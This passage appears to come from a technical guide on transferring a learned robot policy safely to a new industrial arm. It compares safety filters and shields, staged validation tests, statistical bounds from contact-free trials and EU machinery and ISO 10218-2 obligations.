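| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |

With the unfamiliar filter, Piper had collisions in 140 of 250 episodes instead of 129. The difference could be chance, but the filter clearly didn't help. A company couldn't have predicted this from Piper's specifications, since Piper has six joints per arm like most of the other robots.

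Filters trained partly on Aloha-AgileX cut that robot's collisions to 13.3%, the best result in the table, but this is misleading because average task success also fell from 24% to about 2%. An arm that rarely finishes its task has fewer chances to hit the carton.

The force figures include episodes without contact as zeros, so they depend on both how often the robot touched the carton and how hard. Dividing by the collision rate gives the average force in episodes with a collision, which was about 280 N without a filter. On familiar robots, the filter left this almost unchanged at about 285 N, so the whole improvement came from having fewer collisions. On unfamiliar robots, the filter reduced it to about 207 N. These are typical forces during contact with a fixed carton, not peak forces, and an engineer can't compare them with the limits for a worker's chest or hand.

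Tabbara and colleagues also built a version on X-VLA, which doesn't supply link positions. On unfamiliar robots, it lowered the collision rate to 53.8% but raised the average force to 247 N, so a filter can prevent some collisions while making the rest more forceful.

### The seven-jointed Franka

The Franka was the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six. The filter for this test had never controlled a seventh joint, but it still lowered the collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4% and raised task success from 40.4% to 45.2%.

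Tabbara and colleagues retrained the filter with parts of its design removed to find out which ones mattered. Without the added link information, the Franka's collision rate was 66.4%, about the same as with no filter. Without the distance and direction to each part of the scene, it was 79.2%, and without either, it was 76.0%. A filter that lacks a good description of the body can therefore lead to more collisions on a new robot than having no filter.

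Each of these figures comes from a single trained filter and 250 episodes. The differences nearly disappear when averaged over all five unfamiliar robots, with a collision rate of 49.8% for the full version and 49.7% to 53.4% for the reduced versions. On familiar robots, the version without either addition did slightly better than the full one, with fewer collisions and a success rate of 31.3% compared with 23.7%. The Franka result justifies testing the idea further, but it doesn't establish that the additions help in general.

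Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee, that collision rates remain high, and that they have not tested it on hardware. They add that HoloBrain-0 may have seen the "unfamiliar" robot during its own training, in which case only the filter was new to that robot. The filter is also too slow for real-time use, since one evaluation takes 73 ms on their graphics card and the robot needs a new command every 40 ms. A simulation can be paused during the evaluation, but a real arm would have moved on by almost two steps.

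### Whether robots should share safety reasoning

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, accept that robots can share perception and prediction, since a door swings the same way whichever robot opens it. They object to sharing anything that depends on a robot's physical limits. A network that learns stopping distances from a pool of robots has to estimate a new robot's stopping distance from that data, and a wrong estimate can cause a collision. They would put stopping distance, outline and joint limits in a separate module for each robot.

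In their system, a policy and other programs propose up to 16 short movements. A learned model predicts what each would lead to over the next two seconds and ranks them by expected progress, risk of collision and its own uncertainty. Zhong and colleagues call the separate module a shield. It applies eight fixed checks:

- collisions with mapped obstacles
- joint angles
- speed and acceleration
- balance
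- slopes and steps
- stopping distance
- collisions of the robot with itself
- forbidden areas

The robot executes the highest-ranked movement that passes all eight checks. If none passes, it makes a safe stop that engineers have verified in advance. It can then back up along its recent path, look for new movements or ask a person for help.

The stopping-distance check does a similar job to the value function. The shield accepts a movement only if the robot could still make its safe stop afterward. This is stricter than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability because it considers only that stop instead of the best possible escape, but an engineer can measure and verify the stop on the actual arm.

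Zhong and colleagues prove that every chosen movement has passed the shield's check, however badly the learned model performs. The proof is short because the learned model can only reorder movements that the shield allows. This prevents collisions only if the shield's model of the robot is conservative and the space that the sensors report as free really is free. They exclude unmodeled payloads, sensor blind spots, soft obstacles, and a person who steps into the path after the check.

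The payload assumption is easy to break. Suppose an engineer measured arm B's stopping distance with an empty gripper and entered 8 cm, but the arm needs 12 cm with a 9 kg casting. The shield would allow a movement that ends 10 cm from an obstacle, and the arm would hit the obstacle. The guarantee would still be true as stated, because the movement passed every check.

They ran 600 episodes per version in LIBERO-Long, a part of the LIBERO benchmark:

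| Version | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With a check of the next step only | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Learned ranking mainly makes the robot more useful, because it chooses among the permitted movements rather than only removing the forbidden ones. The full system's success rate is 7 points higher than that of the shield alone, which is a statistically significant difference. It is also 3 points higher than that of ranking alone, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant.

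Collisions still occurred in 3% of episodes, even in a simulator. When the system chose at random among the movements the same shield permitted, the rate was 7%. Movements that pass all eight checks can evidently still lead to collisions, and the policy's choices among them affect how often that happens.

Zhong and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their main claim about different robots. They planned a comparison across several robots but have not run it. Their argument for separate modules is based on reasoning, while Tabbara and colleagues have measured what happens when robots share a filter.

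Like the shield, CrossSafe reads the geometry and joint speed limits from a description of the robot, and its replacement movements cannot exceed those limits. It learns from other robots how to judge whether a movement will end in a collision. It makes this judgment directly from camera images, which is useful at a cluttered bench where nobody maintains a map of the objects. The shield needs such a map, and the map can be wrong too.

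For arm B, the results favor separate modules. A learned judgment that fails without warning on one robot in five is a poor basis for protection. The company can measure arm B's stopping distance and look up its joint limits, so it has no reason to let a network estimate them. A learned filter could still run in front of the shield to catch objects missing from the map, provided it can only make the arm more cautious.

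### Computing with the robot's own joints

Two other methods calculate each link's position from a model of the robot running the policy. Neither method learns anything about safety, so there is no need to work out what robots can share.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Body Guard*, treat each joint angle as one axis of a space, so that a single point describes the pose of the whole arm. Before each step, their program does the following:

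1. It picks many random poses close to the present one and checks in a simulator whether any part of the arm would touch an obstacle or another part of the arm.
2. If too many poses collide, it cuts away the side of the region where they lie and picks new ones.
3. It stops when a statistical test indicates that nearly all of the remaining region is free.
4. It shortens the policy's movement in proportion to the free space in that direction.

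If the free region in one direction extends only 40% as far as the longest permitted step, the program shortens every movement in that direction to 40% of its original length, including small ones that were already safe. The arm therefore slows down as any of its links nears an obstacle. This looks like the learned slowdown on arm A, but the program recalculates it for whichever robot is running.

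The guarantee concerns the region. With enough samples, the probability that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the region collides is at most $\delta$. The number of samples is

$$M \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,\tau^2}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting of the test, usually 0.5. For $\varepsilon = 2\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the program needs about 1,840 poses. If the policy plans 16 steps ahead, the permitted chance of error adds up to 16%.

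A region that is 98% free can still contain the one bad pose that the policy is moving the robot toward. Beaudin and colleagues assume that the robot is equally likely to end up anywhere in the region. This seems doubtful for a policy that reaches toward objects, and they partly compensate by checking extra poses around the intended movement. The calculation also covers only poses, not momentum, so it relies on the arm being able to stop within a step or so. The guarantee applies only when the test passes in time; otherwise, the program moves the arm toward the middle of the region.

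A simulated Franka picking a can out of a cluttered bin was in collision during 31.3% of time steps without the filter and 0.04% with it (the paper also gives 0.02%). The filter also lowered task success from 73.3% to 66.4%. With an earlier filter called RAIL, the robot was in collision during 0.8% of time steps and task success was 53.2%. Because the collision figures are shares of time steps, they don't show how many episodes included a collision. At about 1,057 steps per episode, 0.04% means roughly 85 colliding steps in 200 episodes, which could all belong to one episode or be spread over 85.

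The real-robot test is easier to interpret. Beaudin and colleagues put a cylinder in the usual path of an xArm7 robot arm. Without the filter, the arm hit the cylinder in all 25 runs. With it, the arm touched nothing in 25 runs, but the success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the filter repeatedly pushed the arm away from the cylinder and the policy pushed it back.

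EmbodiSteer corrects the movement while the policy is still composing it. It works with diffusion policies, which repeatedly adjust a random draft, as π0.7 does. Wang and colleagues trained theirs only on hand movements, partly recorded with a handheld gripper and no arm at all. When the policy runs, their program keeps the draft as joint angles of the target robot. At each of 16 steps it calculates where the hand would go, lets the policy improve the hand's path, and converts the result back into joint angles. It then looks for the smallest correction $\Delta q$ to the joint angles that moves the whole arm away from obstacles:

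$$\min_{\Delta q}\; \tfrac12\,\Delta q^T\left(J^T W J + \lambda I\right)\Delta q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(q)^T \Delta q \ge \gamma\left[d_{\text{safe}} - h(q)\right]$$

The condition on the right requires the correction to make up the missing clearance. If the elbow is 3 cm from a shelf and the margin $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 5 cm, the correction has to add about 2 cm when $\gamma = 1$. The filter minimizes the expression on the left. The first part of that expression uses the Jacobian $J$ to penalize corrections that move the hand, with weights $W$ for position and rotation, and $\lambda$ adds a small penalty for any joint movement. An arm with a spare joint can therefore lower its elbow with little penalty. The two-link arm B has no spare joint, so it can't lower its elbow slightly without moving its hand.

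Across nine simulated arms and three tasks, this steering cut the collision rate from 57.6% to 11.5% and raised the success rate from 35.7% to 64.2%. Correcting the finished movement once, instead of at every step, gave a collision rate of 17.9% and a success rate of 57.0%. On two real arms, a UR5 and a Franka Panda, collisions fell from 58 of 60 trials to 4, and successes rose from 25 to 47. The policy had succeeded in 49 of 60 trials without obstacles, so steering around them reduced success only slightly.

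The results again depended on the arm. In the faucet task, steering lowered the Panda's collision rate from 94% to 42%, but the Rizon4 arm's rate stayed at 88%. Wang and colleagues explain that the method makes small local corrections and doesn't plan a different route well in advance, so it may fail when the only safe route is far from the policy's. They don't guarantee that the resulting movement will avoid collisions.

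### What each method needs on arm B

| Method | What the company has to supply | What is guaranteed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossSafe | A description of the links and joints, and calibrated depth cameras | Nothing | It misjudges movements on an unfamiliar body, as on Piper |
| Zhong and colleagues' shield | Exact outline, joint limits and braking data, a verified safe stop, and a map of occupied space | Every chosen movement passes the eight checks | The data or the map is wrong, or the robot gets stuck |
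| Any-Body Guard | A description of the links and joints, a collision checker, and the positions of all objects | For a still scene, a bound on how much of the computed region is likely to collide | An object is missing, or the arm moves back and forth in front of an obstacle |
| EmbodiSteer | A description of the links and joints, and obstacles as boxes in known positions | Nothing | Small corrections cannot find a safe route, as on the Rizon4 |

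None of the four methods requires new demonstrations on arm B, which is an advantage over fine-tuning, but they do need an accurate description of the robot. Manufacturers usually supply a file with the links and joints of the bare arm, and the company has to add the gripper, any cables and the part being carried. If the model omits a 30 cm bracket, the bracket can hit the shelf even when every link stays clear.

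For the shelf and the bench, which don't move, the company could use EmbodiSteer or Any-Body Guard to keep arm B useful near obstacles, then a fixed shield to reject any movement that still breaks a limit. EmbodiSteer is an option only if the company's policy is a diffusion policy that outputs hand movements.

None of the experiments included a person moving near the robot. Beaudin and colleagues leave people to future work, and the other tests used stationary obstacles. A filter can also endanger someone it has no data about. When it pushes the elbow down from the shelf, the elbow may swing toward a worker standing beside the arm. The controller's speed limit therefore has to apply to the filter's corrections as well as the policy's commands, and a separate sensor still has to stop the arm when someone approaches.

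A filter conflicts with the task at the handover, because arm B can't deliver the part if the filter keeps it 5 cm from the worker's hand. The engineer can exempt the gripper and keep the margin for the elbow and forearm, but then the filter no longer protects the hand from the gripper. In the last few centimeters, the controller's 0.10 m/s speed limit provides that protection.

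## Testing the adapted robot before it works near people

Arm B now has a speed limit, grip settings, a sensor that triggers its brakes and a filter that keeps its elbow away from the shelf. The company has mostly checked these one at a time, but they can interfere with each other. For example, the arm may brake correctly when someone approaches but drop a 9 kg casting, because the engineer tested the grip with a lighter part. The company therefore needs to test the complete robot before anyone stands at the bench.

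Counting successful handovers can't replace these tests, because the count doesn't measure speed or contact. Some handovers also fail because the robot behaved safely. For example, an arm that stops for a hand in its path may run out of time to deliver the part.

### From simulation to full speed

Everyone stays out of the robot's reach throughout this sequence. The forces, speeds and stopping times come from the earlier calculations. The tolerances and numbers of runs are invented, and a company should choose its own before testing starts so that a disappointing result can't influence the choice.

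| Stage | Measurement | Pass criterion | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in simulation | Gap between each link and the nearest obstacle, joint angles, speed | At least 5 cm of clearance and no joint limit reached in 1,000 runs | Any contact, or a replayed recording that leaves its original path |
| Empty cell at a quarter of normal speed | Path, speed, distance traveled after a stop command | Path within 1 cm of the simulation, and a stop after every command | Movement without a command, or a stop command that fails |
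| Dummies and fragile objects | Peak force on a trapped dummy hand, grip force, damaged parts | At most 127 N on the hand, less than 30 N of grip, and 59 undamaged parts in a row | More than 140 N on the hand, or a broken part |
| Rare situations | Remaining gap between the arm and the dummy once the arm is still | A gap in all 59 runs of each situation | Any contact, or a restart while the dummy is still in the way |
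| Full speed and payload | Stopping time at full reach with 10 kg, including the gripper | At most 0.4 s in every run, and the rare situations passed again | A longer stop, or a part that slips |

Simulation is good at finding geometric faults, such as the elbow hitting the shelf, provided the model includes the gripper and the longest part. It is much less reliable for forces and stopping distances, which depend on masses and braking figures entered by hand. The engineer therefore compares the simulation with the real arm in the empty cell. If the simulated arm stops within 2 cm and the real one needs 6 cm, the engineer corrects the model and repeats the first stage, because the clearances were based on the wrong stopping distance.

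The 127 N criterion is about 10% below the 140 N limit for lasting contact. The collision formula predicts 137 N at 0.10 m/s, so arm B may have to slow to about 0.093 m/s to pass. Measurements should include the lowest positions closest to the base, where real arms have hit hardest.

To test rare situations, the engineer mounts a dummy hand on a rail and moves it into the arm's path at up to 2 m/s. The hand has to enter at different times, because the policy responds latest when the hand appears just after a new plan. If the policy makes a new plan every 0.5 s, an arm moving at 0.6 m/s can travel 30 cm before the next one. Other runs should include a hand that withdraws and returns, a part that slips while the arm is carrying it, and a camera that stops sending images.

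The engineer runs each situation with the safety sensor connected to the brakes, and arm B passes or fails based on these runs. In a second set of runs, the engineer uses a soft dummy and disconnects the sensor's signal to see what the policy does by itself. The results help track learned caution, but a good score in the second set shouldn't make up for a failure in the first.

The robot also has to stay stopped. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, points out that the system has to confirm a movement has stopped before it sends a conflicting one, because asking a skill to cancel isn't enough. On arm B, the engineer lets the policy keep sending commands after the sensor triggers and checks that the arm stays still.

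Arm B has to pass the rare situations again at full speed and with a full load, because both can increase the separation distance it needs. With the same braking deceleration, the distance before allowances grows from about 0.34 m at 0.15 m/s to 0.98 m at 0.6 m/s. If a full load lengthens the stop from 0.4 s to 0.5 s, the distance including allowances grows to 1.37 m, so the sensor's 1.2 m setting is too short.

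If a stage fails, the engineer fixes the fault and repeats that stage and any earlier one the fix could affect. After retraining the policy, the engineer returns arm B to simulation, because its movements may have changed anywhere in the task. After the last stage, the first handover to a person should be to a trained tester and use a blunt, soft object, with a colleague at the emergency stop.

### How much a clean record proves

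Suppose arm B completes $n$ trials without unwanted contact. If the true probability of contact in each trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, this is close to $3/n$. The last column below converts the bound into contacts per day if arm B makes 500 handovers a day.

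| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Contacts per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

A robot that touches someone 29 times a day could still complete 50 trials without contact. Lowering the upper bound on the contact rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without contact, or 50 hours at one minute per trial, including resets. A single contact in 50 trials raises the bound to 9.1%, and the company would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further contact, to bring it down to 0.1%.

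Even 3,000 ordinary handovers provide little evidence about how arm B responds to a hand in its path. In the earlier example, a worker reached across the bench unexpectedly in one of every 200 handovers, so 3,000 trials would include about 15 such reaches. If arm B avoids contact in all 15, the upper bound on its contact rate in that situation is still 18%.

Staging the situation is much more efficient. After 59 clean runs with the moving dummy, the upper bound on the chance of contact during a reach is about 5%. If reaches happen in 0.5% of handovers, they cause contact in at most 0.5% × 5% = 0.025% of handovers, or one in 4,000. This figure assumes that the estimate of how often people reach across is accurate and that the dummy looks and moves like a real hand. It also covers only reaches, so every other dangerous situation needs its own runs.

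### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions arm B will meet at work. Fifty runs with the same part, the same lighting and the same starting position come closer to repeating one trial. A standard approximation for trials grouped into sessions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per session and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a session are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With $\rho = 0.1$, 250 clean trials in five sessions of 50 count as about 42, and the bound rises from 1.2% to 6.8%. The same number in 25 sessions of 10 counts as about 132, with a bound of 2.3%. The company therefore learns more by testing for an hour on many different days than by testing all day for a week.

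Repeating the test until the robot passes can also make the result misleading. A robot with a true contact rate of 6% per trial has a 4.5% chance of completing 50 trials without contact. If the company makes a useless repair after each failure and starts again, it has a 37% chance of passing within ten attempts. The company should report every attempt, and nobody should change the system during the final test.

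### Why results from several robots cannot simply be pooled

Suppose a developer tests one policy on five robots, including arm B, and gets 50 clean trials from each. The combined 250 trials give a bound of 1.2%, but that bound applies only to the average across the five robots. If arm B touches something in 5% of trials and the other four robots never do, there is still a 7.7% chance that all 250 trials are clean. Arm B's 50 trials support only the bound of 5.8%.

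When the CrossSafe filter ran on robots absent from its training data, collision rates ranged from 40.0% to 60.4%. An average would have overstated the collision rate for some arms and understated it for others.

Pooling can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an analysis of 42 pairs of source and target robots. Each pair was trained three times with different random starting values, and the analysis treated all 126 rows as independent. Averaging the three runs for each pair widened the confidence interval but did not change the conclusion. In a similar analysis of walking robots, the apparent effect was no longer statistically significant when the data were analyzed as 12 pairs instead of 36 rows.

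Source-target pairs that share a target robot aren't independent. The preprint compares two ways of predicting how well a skill will transfer. One used the physical difference between the two robots, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the results. The other used no information about the source robot, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.58. The gap appeared significant when the 42 pairs were treated as independent, but not when the analysis accounted for shared targets.

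These experiments measured task performance rather than safety, so they can't show how contact rates transfer. But they give the company reason not to assume arm B is safe just because a similar-looking arm was. A statistical model could combine the robots' results while letting each robot have its own contact rate, but five robots would provide little evidence of how much the rates vary.

### What researchers and developers report

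In the survey by Domae and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the category for safety and recovery stayed empty. What we can conclude from this depends on how they sorted the methods. Three researchers independently placed 21 systems, or groups of related systems, on a map with two axes. One axis describes what robots share, from task goals to information about the body, and the other describes where most of the work remains on a new robot.

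Each researcher chose one category per axis, and the team then reread the papers to settle disagreements. The final count was 2 groups for connecting plans to skills, 12 for aligning commands with the controller, 7 for contact and force, and none for safety and recovery.

All three raters agreed on what was shared in 16 of the 21 cases, but they agreed on where work remained in only 10. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for what was shared and 0.33 for where work remained. The empty safety row is on the second, less reliable axis, although nearly all the disagreements on that axis were between neighboring categories, mostly controller alignment and contact.

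The coding rules also made an empty row likely. A group belonged in the safety row only if safe stopping, recovery, failure detection or sustained operation was a central unresolved part of the method. A system that needed months of safety work could still be placed in another row because its commands didn't yet match the new robot's controller. The researchers chose the 21 groups as representative examples of ways to share skills, and didn't include learned safety filters such as CrossSafe. The empty row therefore suggests only that safety was not the central problem in this selection. It doesn't show that nobody works on safe transfer or that these developers skipped safety tests.

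For seven of the nine method groups in the survey, the researchers found no counts of safety events, interventions or recoveries in the papers or their public supplements. For three groups, they couldn't establish the setup or calibration in enough detail. Without counts of interventions, a reader can't tell whether a robot succeeded by itself or with a person repeatedly pressing the stop button.

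Google DeepMind tracked collision rates and motion quality for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 but didn't publish the figures. The tests also included red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, and checks of how well the model coped with unfamiliar conditions. The model card sensibly limits its safety statement to "specific physical embodiments", but the statement doesn't name those robots. According to the card, the evaluation covered mainly standing two-armed robots, and risks from mobile platforms and whole-body control were out of scope. A company with a single arm like arm B can't use these tests as evidence about its own robot.

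The card advises building safety in layers, from a reasoning model down to hardware-specific protection. The company should test each layer separately and then look for conditions that make several fail at once. Suppose the policy fails to avoid a hand in 5% of reaches and the safety sensor misses the hand in 1%. If the failures are independent, both happen in 0.05% of reaches. But a dark sleeve might hide the hand from both the policy's camera and an optical sensor, and the combined rate could then approach 1%.

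### A report card for arm B

Domae and colleagues propose a report card with 11 items for any result on a new robot. Here is a short version for arm B, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source robot | Arm A: 12 kg of moving parts, 1 kg payload including gripper, soft fingers, wrist force sensor |
| Target robot | Arm B: 30 kg of moving parts, 10 kg payload including gripper, hard fingers, no force sensor |
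| Shared structure | The policy, including its slowdown near hands |
| Modified components | Action statistics, controller limits, gripper settings |
| Target-robot data | 150 ordinary handovers and 30 with a dummy hand |
| Model updates | All weights |
| Calibration and setup | Camera position, coordinate axes, payload setting, 15 commands per second |
| Real-robot operation | 60 hours and 410 resets before the final test |
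| Safety, intervention and recovery | No unwanted contact, 3 stops by an operator, speed clamp active in 212 of 250 approaches |
| Evaluation | 231 successes in 250 handovers over 25 sessions, and 59 staged reaches without contact |
| Failure causes | 11 slips, 5 wrong parts, 3 operator stops |

The success rate is 92%, but the clamp acted in 85% of approaches, which can't be inferred from the success rate. Before changing the limit, whoever maintains the cell has to know how often the clamp acted.

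The card has no item for physical measurements. The company should add peak contact force, approach speed and stopping distance, because "no unwanted contact" doesn't show how hard a contact would have been.

Domae and colleagues also suggest an Embodiment Adaptation Curve, which plots performance against the work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations or human interventions. The curve shows whether a method works after a few demonstrations or needs hundreds. They could draw one for MOTIF, which was tested with 1 to 50 demonstrations, but for Track2Act they had only two conditions, one without a robot-specific correction policy and one with a policy trained on 400 recordings.

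Google DeepMind's chart already plots success against hours of data per task, but it includes no safety measure. The company could also plot arm B's speed near the dummy hand against the same hours. If success rises from 60% to 92% while that speed rises from 0.1 to 0.4 m/s, the extra demonstrations have made arm B better at its task but more dangerous. Hours of data can still understate the effort of adapting the robot, because a team that records few demonstrations may have spent weeks adjusting the controller instead.

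### What the rules require after a change

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, covers the whole application, not only the arm, so changing the gripper, the payload or the task software changes the application.

According to the standard, risks vary with the robot, its safety functions and its programs. It has separate clauses on risk assessment, payload settings, exchangeable grippers, safety parameters and the validation of contact limits. A company that follows it should revisit the risk assessment and repeat every check that the change of robot could affect. A company that assembles its own cell can be both the robot's user and its integrator, so it can't leave this work to the arm's manufacturer.

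Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European edition, approved on 3 January 2025, replaced ISO's 2011 text. In the European Union, a robot that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

The legal duties come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. According to the text consolidated on 29 May 2026, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. The company should check for later amendments.

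Arm B's cell is a new machine, not a modified version of arm A's. Under the regulation, anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer. On a plain reading, a company that combines arm B, a gripper and a safety sensor into a handover cell is the manufacturer of that cell and has to assess its risks from the beginning. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use, but a commercial arm on a production bench is unlikely to qualify.

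A later change to the robot may count as a "substantial modification" under European Union rules. The definition covers physical and digital changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Under the old directive, manufacturers, integrators and national bodies largely had to judge for themselves what counted as substantial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

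The table applies the definition to some possible changes. The answers are interpretations, and an authority might disagree.

| Later change to arm B's cell | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Softer finger pads that the original assessment covered | No | The manufacturer planned the change |
| An unplanned, stronger gripper that needs a contact sensor wired into the safety controller | Yes | The added risk requires a protective device and a changed safety system |
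| An unplanned, heavier payload that needs a reinforced mount | Yes | The added risk requires more mechanical strength |
| New policy weights, with existing hard limits that still provide enough protection | Probably not | No new guard or protective device is necessary |
| New policy weights that move the arm closer to a walkway, so the cell needs another scanner | Probably yes | A digital change has created a need for a new protective device |

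Under the definition, a change may not count as substantial if new weights increase the risk but the engineer can restore safety by lowering an existing speed limit. The company should still repeat the relevant tests, because a mistake in that limit could injure someone.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including carrying out the required conformity assessment and declaring, on their sole responsibility, that the machine meets the regulation. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on these duties if they make a modification that might affect compliance. The regulation's list of economic operators doesn't mention AI model developers, so if a supplier installs new weights remotely, it may be unclear who made the change. The company should settle that in the contract and block automatic updates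 until arm B has passed its tests again.

If the company relies on the policy for protection, it could face another obligation. The regulation has specific assessment procedures for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether a policy with fixed weights counts as self-evolving is open to interpretation, but the company can largely avoid the question by using a conventional sensor and controller for the safety functions.
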